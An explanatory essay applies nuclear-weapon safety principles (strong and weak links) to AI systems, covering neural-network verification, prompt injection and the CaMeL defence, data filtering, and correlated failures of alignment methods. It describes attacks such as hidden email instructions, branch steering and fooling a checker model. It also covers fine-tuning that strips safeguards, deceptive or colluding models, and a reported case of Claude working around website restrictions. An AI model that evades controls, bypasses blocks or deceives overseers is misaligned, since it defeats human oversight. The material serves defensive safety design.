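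A better choice would be 010 for closed and 101 for open. The same surge would produce 111, which would leave the door closed. Opening it would take two flips from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0. As with a balanced unique signal, a simple repeated fault is less likely to produce the required pattern.

Armstrong and colleagues use a related approach for extreme environments. They simulate how a physical disturbance such as radiation affects a circuit, then add the resulting changes in its digital values to the formal model. This makes the proof much more relevant to a damaged system, but the simulation needs a description of the damaged circuit, which nobody can supply in advance for every crash.

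The requirements can be wrong too. Leveson and Turner note that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors, and that most computer-related accidents had come from mistakes in the requirements, such as leaving out a condition of the system or its surroundings. A proof that a program meets its requirements will not show what they omit.

Formal proof is still very useful for the simple hardware that makes the final decision. A comparator or discriminator has far fewer states than a large program, so engineers can check both the design and its stated assumptions more thoroughly. Those assumptions must hold in the physical device for as long as safety depends on them.

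### Whether erasing a key is a weak link

If a device cannot operate without a cryptographic key, permanently erasing the key disables it, much as destroying the firing capacitor disables a warhead. But erasure is usually an active protection, and a crash could disable the sensor, circuit or power supply it needs.

A similar action is the "resafe" command, which erases a unique signal from a bomb's buffer. Spray and Cooper class it as an operation for normal environments, so designers cannot count on it in a fire.

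Williams lists erasing the encryption key in a crashed police drone as an operation that needs protection from accidental activation. If the key were erased during a normal flight, the operator might lose control of the drone or its data. Making erasure easier to trigger would help after a crash but would also make accidental erasure in flight more likely.

Memory that loses its contents when the power fails is closer to a weak link, because it needs no erase command. But a crash may leave the battery connected, and some memory chips keep their contents for a while after losing power, especially when cold. Erasing the key, whether by command or by loss of power, is not permanent in practice if the system can automatically fetch another copy. A distant backup that only a person can restore is much less of a problem.

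Heat could provide a more predictable mechanism. Designers might store the only local copy of the key in a memory chip that a fire would destroy before it damaged the switch blocking the dangerous energy. As with a capacitor, they would have to show that the chip fails permanently and always heats up soon enough.

Even then, destroying the key would disable only the functions that need it. The software could no longer produce a valid command, but a fallen power line could still run a motor directly. A key would protect as well as a warhead's capacitor does only if the dangerous operation were physically impossible without the information the key unlocks.

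## Whether a learned AI component can have a strong link

Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program, so an engineer can at least read them. A learned component gets its behaviour from training, in which a computer adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the component does well on examples. Nobody writes a rule for when it should open a door, so engineers have none to inspect.

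An airlock could use a learned component in two ways. The component could replace the discriminator and control whether the outer door may open. This design is safe only if the component itself meets the conditions for assured safety. Or the component could only request an opening, while a physical strong link keeps power from the motor until a person sends the unique signal. The component is then ordinary equipment outside the barrier.

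### What a proof can cover

Most learned components are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple calculations. A program called a verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the range produces an unsafe output.

A made-up network with one input, x, shows how this works. It calculates h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5), then outputs y = h₁ − h₂. Suppose x is between 0 and 1, and y must stay below 0.8. A simple verifier works out the range of each part separately. It finds that h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at least 0, so y might be as high as 1, and the proof fails. The verifier then splits the input range:

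- If x is between 0 and 0.5, y is at most 0.5.
- If x is between 0.5 and 0.75, h₁ is at most 0.75 and h₂ is at least 0, so y is at most 0.75.
- If x is between 0.75 and 1, h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at least 0.25, so y is again at most 0.75.

This proves the property for every possible x, which no number of tests could do. But large networks may need an enormous number of splits. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete. Any proof they produce should be right, but they may fail to reach an answer.

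Neural network verification has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 24 main sets. The winning tool in 2026 settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or about 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

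Some of these proofs are close to what a strong link would need. One set of problems uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only 300 neurons and five inputs, so a proof can cover a whole range of encounters. Another set requires proofs that hold in every state of a control system, but these systems have only two to six dimensions.

For larger networks, the proofs cover much less. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters and classified photographs. Its 18 cases test whether small changes to a particular photograph, sometimes to a single pixel, can change the classification. A similar proof for a road sign would show that the network still recognises the sign in slightly altered versions of one picture. It would not cover the same sign under snow unless somebody had anticipated snow and described it mathematically,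 whereas assured safety is supposed to cover accidents that nobody listed.

Ladner and colleagues also give results for networks trained to be provably robust. One classified about 85 per cent of small test images correctly. A leading verifier could prove for only 60 per cent of the images that the answer was right and would stay right after any tiny change to the pixels. A missing proof does not mean that the network would fail, but Sandia gives no credit for a safe response that engineers cannot establish. The share of images without a proof, 40 per cent, is far above a limit of one failure in 1,000.

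The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and another leading tool had 94. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer running the network rounds its numbers, so a result very close to the safety limit can depend on the software that does the arithmetic. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce proofs that others can check.

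### Why text is harder

A language model reads and writes text in small units called tokens. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length (*From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, 2026). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens. A verifier that can only feed in text and check the output may have to try them all. To avoid this, engineers must restrict the inputs to a set with a known structure, such as a fixed command format.

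Other methods analyze the model's internals. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves limits on attention, the calculation that determines how strongly one token affects another, in the first two layers of GPT-2. With 124 million parameters, that model is very small by current standards. The main tests used only five text samples. The result is progress on a hard problem, but a limit on attention in an early layer does not establish what the model will write.

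*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no finite verifier can certify every behaviour that complies with a policy, however much computing power it has. A strong link must never approve a dangerous request, but it may refuse a safe one, because a dud is acceptable in an abnormal environment. The theorem therefore limits how useful a verified system can be more than how safe it can be.

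### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want guarantees for whole AI systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes research on systems that are certain to meet their specification, or that meet it with a guaranteed probability. One approach is to turn part of what a network has learned into ordinary code and verify that code. This will not work for everything a network learns, just as a physicist can usually write down how to steer a rocket but not how they recognise a parent's face.

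Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" usually have three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are safe, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Proponents argue that testing is not enough against a capable adversary, because it will look for cases the tests missed. They want proofs that cover every attack available to a defined class of adversaries.

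Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out the threats directly. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that engineers have known about such practical limits for decades, and doubts that proofs will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. A proponent's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, treats these as the two most substantive published critiques.

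Much of the disagreement is about how much the world model has to cover. Sandia's engineers had imperfect heat models, so they made safety depend on a few parts whose properties they could measure. The proponents have a good case for an airlock door behind a strong link, because the model needs to cover only a motor, a switch and the wiring near them. The critics have a good case when the system is an assistant that must never cause harm through what it writes, because the model would then have to cover how people respond to text.

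The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2025), a British research funder, has moved towards the easier kind of problem. It dropped the planned machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme and widened its work on mathematical tools, including tools for verifying software and hardware. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency says it expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. In its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, it still asks which systems and behaviours can be modelled formally. The change of plan does not show that the original aim was impossible.

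### One channel for instructions and data

A strong link responds only to its own signal, but a language model receives the user's request and the text of an email or web page as one stream of tokens. An instruction in either can affect what the model does, so text from any source can operate it, much as any 28-volt source could operate an old ready/safe switch.

Attackers use this in prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that a model will read. For example, an email might tell an assistant to forward the user's messages to a stranger. The programmer Simon Willison knows of no reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one kind of text while safely processing another. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he also rejects filters that catch 99 per cent of attacks. If each attack independently had a 1 per cent chance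 of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, puts the separation outside the models. It uses two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. Suppose a user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder:

1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short plan in a restricted form of the Python programming language: get the email, extract the address, send the reminder.
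2. The second model reads the email and returns an address. It cannot send anything or use any other tool.
3. The interpreter carries out the plan and labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against written policies. If the address came from an untrusted email, it can block the message or ask the user to approve it.

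A hidden instruction in the email cannot add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never sees the email. The instruction could still make the second model return the attacker's address. Willison's earlier two-model design had this weakness, and CaMeL added the labels and policies to deal with it.

AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office tasks that contain such attacks. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks while completing about as many tasks as before. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to several cooperating agents, so that text from a poisoned database is still treated as untrusted when one agent passes it to another.

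CaMeL is the closest thing to incompatibility that language-model agents have, but its guarantees have gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical analysis, concludes that CaMeL offers no sound guarantee for the arbitrary programs that agents can write. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes some of the difficulty to Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to determine in advance where data will go. The policies are another weakness because users have to write and maintain them. If the system asks for approval too often, people may start to approve everything.

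Checking the whole plan before it runs can help. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates each plan into a simple finite-state model and uses a formal checker to test rules such as "no one may disconnect a computer from the network without approval". If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns an example of the violation and the language model can try again. The method sometimes rejects a safe plan because it allows for more loops than could really happen, but a safety device should err in that direction.

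But the rules themselves may be wrong. CaMeLoT can use a language model to turn a written request into a formal rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that such translations usually have the correct form but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on a mistranslated rule could give false confidence.

### When the agent has to look at a screen

The separation is harder to keep when an agent works by clicking on a screen, because it normally looks at the screen before choosing each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) make the first model write a complete plan without seeing the screen, including branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a request to accept cookies. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. On a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, the system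 kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of the leading models.

An attacker still cannot add a branch, but can influence which one the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. This resembles the danger of storing a unique signal in the communication channel, because the harmful action is already in the plan and a single false answer can trigger it.

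The researchers left out CaMeL's data policies because a click has no fixed meaning. A policy can block a payment to an unknown account, but the same click might close a window or delete a file. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes other researchers who openly accept the same trade-off, gaining security by preventing agents from doing arbitrary tasks.

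### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

At a weapon's console, an empty reader cannot send the unique signal because the pattern is stored in a separate component. Developers can try something similar with a language model by leaving dangerous knowledge out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology that could be relevant to weapons, using harmless questions to stand in for dangerous knowledge.

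The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which was about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A second version used a classifier late in training to keep some harmless documents that the list would have removed. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the total computation.

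The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the biology test, in which the model scored each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because these can contain clues. Choosing the longest answer got 46 per cent right on the original test. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

They then tested the models with the missing knowledge supplied in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and included the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models now answered well. A model with a search tool could find such material by itself, so the separation lasts only while nothing else supplies the information.

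This separation is much weaker than the one at the console. Ordinary equipment is unlikely to produce 24 correct events by chance, but information about biology is widely available in libraries and on websites. Filtering also works only for abilities that depend on particular facts. It is hard to see which documents a developer would remove to stop a model from finding ways around restrictions.

The same result can help companies that keep control of their models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a specialist database only when it is working for a trusted user. The database would serve as the plug-in memory key, and the company could remove it afterwards.

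### What permanent failure would mean

A weak link such as a capacitor protects a warhead because it cannot recover once it has melted, and the weapon has no spare. A model's weights are easy to copy, so destroying one set does not disable the model if another remains. If a company had 20 copies and each deletion independently had a 99 per cent chance of success, there would still be an 18 per cent chance that at least one copy survived. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall every copy.

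Removing an ability from the weights is also different from destroying a part. Developers can fine-tune a finished model, or train it further, to suppress dangerous answers. But O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing protections of this kind. The suppressed ability often seems to remain in the model.

One of the methods they tested, circuit breaking, comes close to a weak link. It trains the model so that dangerous material disrupts the model's own internal processing, much as the heat of a fire destroys the capacitor. Unlike filtering, it made models resist answering even when the prompt included the relevant summary. But the protection soon disappeared when the researchers trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, so it lacks the irreversibility a weak link needs.

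Filtering lasted much longer, with the filtered models resisting 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology. That is an impressive improvement, but it measures the effort an attacker needs, not whether the loss of knowledge is permanent. The attack used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training and took about 17 hours on two processors. Retraining combined with a summary in the prompt defeated every protection tested, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

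A fire also destroys the capacitor without anyone having to notice the fire, whereas a model's bad decision does not automatically destroy its weights. Another system would have to recognise the decision in time and delete the weights, which is active protection. Engineers would do better to put the weak link in the equipment that the model controls. If the airlock's only motor burns out, the door stays shut however many copies of the model exist.

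### Methods that fail together

Developers often respond to doubts about any one protection by adding more. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) names ENDS as one of several models for this layered defence. As with a warhead's safety subsystems, extra layers add little protection if they fail together.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how seven methods for making AI systems behave as intended could fail. They consider seven conditions:

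- The method costs more than developers are willing to pay.
- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- A model starts to deceive its developers early in training.
- Several AI systems work together against their overseers.
- Training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in many others.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

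| Method | How it is meant to work | Conditions in which it may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates answers using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
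| Representation engineering | Developers change internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the results | 2 | 0 |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training fail in the same six conditions, and human feedback fails in five of them. These three methods also fit most easily into current training, so a developer could use all of them and gain little independence. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair because the only weakness they clearly share is that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations. Every method except Scientist AI has that weakness.

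Dung and Mai based these entries on judgement rather than measurement, and they call their analysis exploratory. It is also inconsistent in one place. Their table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The analysis is still useful for finding shared causes of failure, as a fault tree is, but it cannot supply the failure rates that a designer would need to multiply.

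Experiments also show why a second model may be a poor check on the first. AI coding agents that wrote the same program separately often made the same mistakes. Foerster and colleagues found another problem when they considered using a second model to check what the first saw on a screen. They altered the pixels of an advertisement to make the first model give a false but plausible answer of the kind the checker would expect, so an attacker would not have to compromise the checker.

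### An accident does not look for the pattern

Sandia's calculations for the unique signal assume that nothing in the accident is trying to produce the right sequence, which is true of fires and crashes. An agent that had read the pattern and could operate the channel would produce the sequence on the first try. The patterns are usually unclassified, and Sandia's safeguards at the console were meant to guard only against a "friendly fiddler".

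Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites and had mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping. An agent can do this without a harmful aim. If training rewards finished tasks, it may also reward finding another route when the first is blocked. A strong link that locks after a wrong event would permanently block stray signals from a loose wire, but an agent might look for a bypass, find a stored copy of the correct signal or ask a person to reset the lock.

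A low error rate also gives less protection against an agent that can search for errors. Suppose a learned discriminator wrongly approves one input in a million. A single random input would almost never get through, but an agent that could try three million random inputs would have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through. An agent that learned from each failure might need far fewer. Designers can limit the number of tries, but they still cannot assume that the inputs will be random.

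Tests are also less informative for a learned component. Solder melts at the same temperature whether or not it is being tested. Dung and Mai discuss the possibility of a capable model behaving well during training and differently once people rely on it. If so, even a long record of good test results would be little evidence of how the model would behave in the situations that matter most.

Protection against an agent therefore needs security as well as accident safety. Designers would have to keep the signal secret, store it where the agent cannot reach it and make sure it comes from an authorised person. The signal would then be similar to the code for a permissive action link. The physical strong link is still useful because it keeps stray power from reaching the motor if a crash damages the computer that checks the code.

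### A learned strong link or a physical one

The best argument for a learned strong link is that many harms cannot be prevented by a physical switch. An email system has to send messages all day, and a physical device cannot distinguish a harmless message from one that reveals a patient's records. A learned component can at least take the content of messages into account. For such systems, the realistic alternative to a learned check may be a crude list of forbidden words or no check at all.

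Small networks make this case stronger. Engineers could freeze the weights of a network like those used to avoid aircraft collisions, limit its inputs to a few sensor readings and prove that a property holds for every input in the allowed range. But if they can state the property precisely enough to prove it, they may also be able to check it directly with a simple circuit, such as a comparator. The network would then only need to make suggestions. Either the network or the circuit would still need a rugged switch behind it.

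The case for a physical strong link begins with Spray and Cooper's rule that a weapon must stay safe whatever its ordinary equipment does. A designer who applies this rule to a learned component does not need to understand how the component works. The strong link is a switch that blocks a dangerous action until it receives a particular signal. It protects against a bad answer, a hidden instruction and a deliberate attempt to cause the action, as long as the component cannot obtain the signal or bypass the switch. Engineers can test the switch and replace the component without repeating the whole safety argument.

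This works only for actions that are rare, pass through a few known points and are safe to refuse. A person can think carefully about opening an airlock once a week, but not about each of hundreds of emails a day. Refusing can also be unsafe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably make the result safe. An agent that stops halfway through a transfer may leave the accounts in a worse state than before.

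The person who sends the signal also needs information that does not come from the learned component. If an astronaut relies on the component's report that the inner door is shut, one false report could produce both the request and the approval. A separate pressure gauge would remove this shared source of error.

Where a physical strong link is possible, a learned component can still act as an additional veto. It might detect that an astronaut's suit is not sealed and keep the door closed even after the correct signal has arrived. If the veto fails, the strong link provides the same protection as it would without the veto. The designers should therefore calculate the risk as if the veto were absent, and expect it to sometimes keep the door shut when opening it would be safe.
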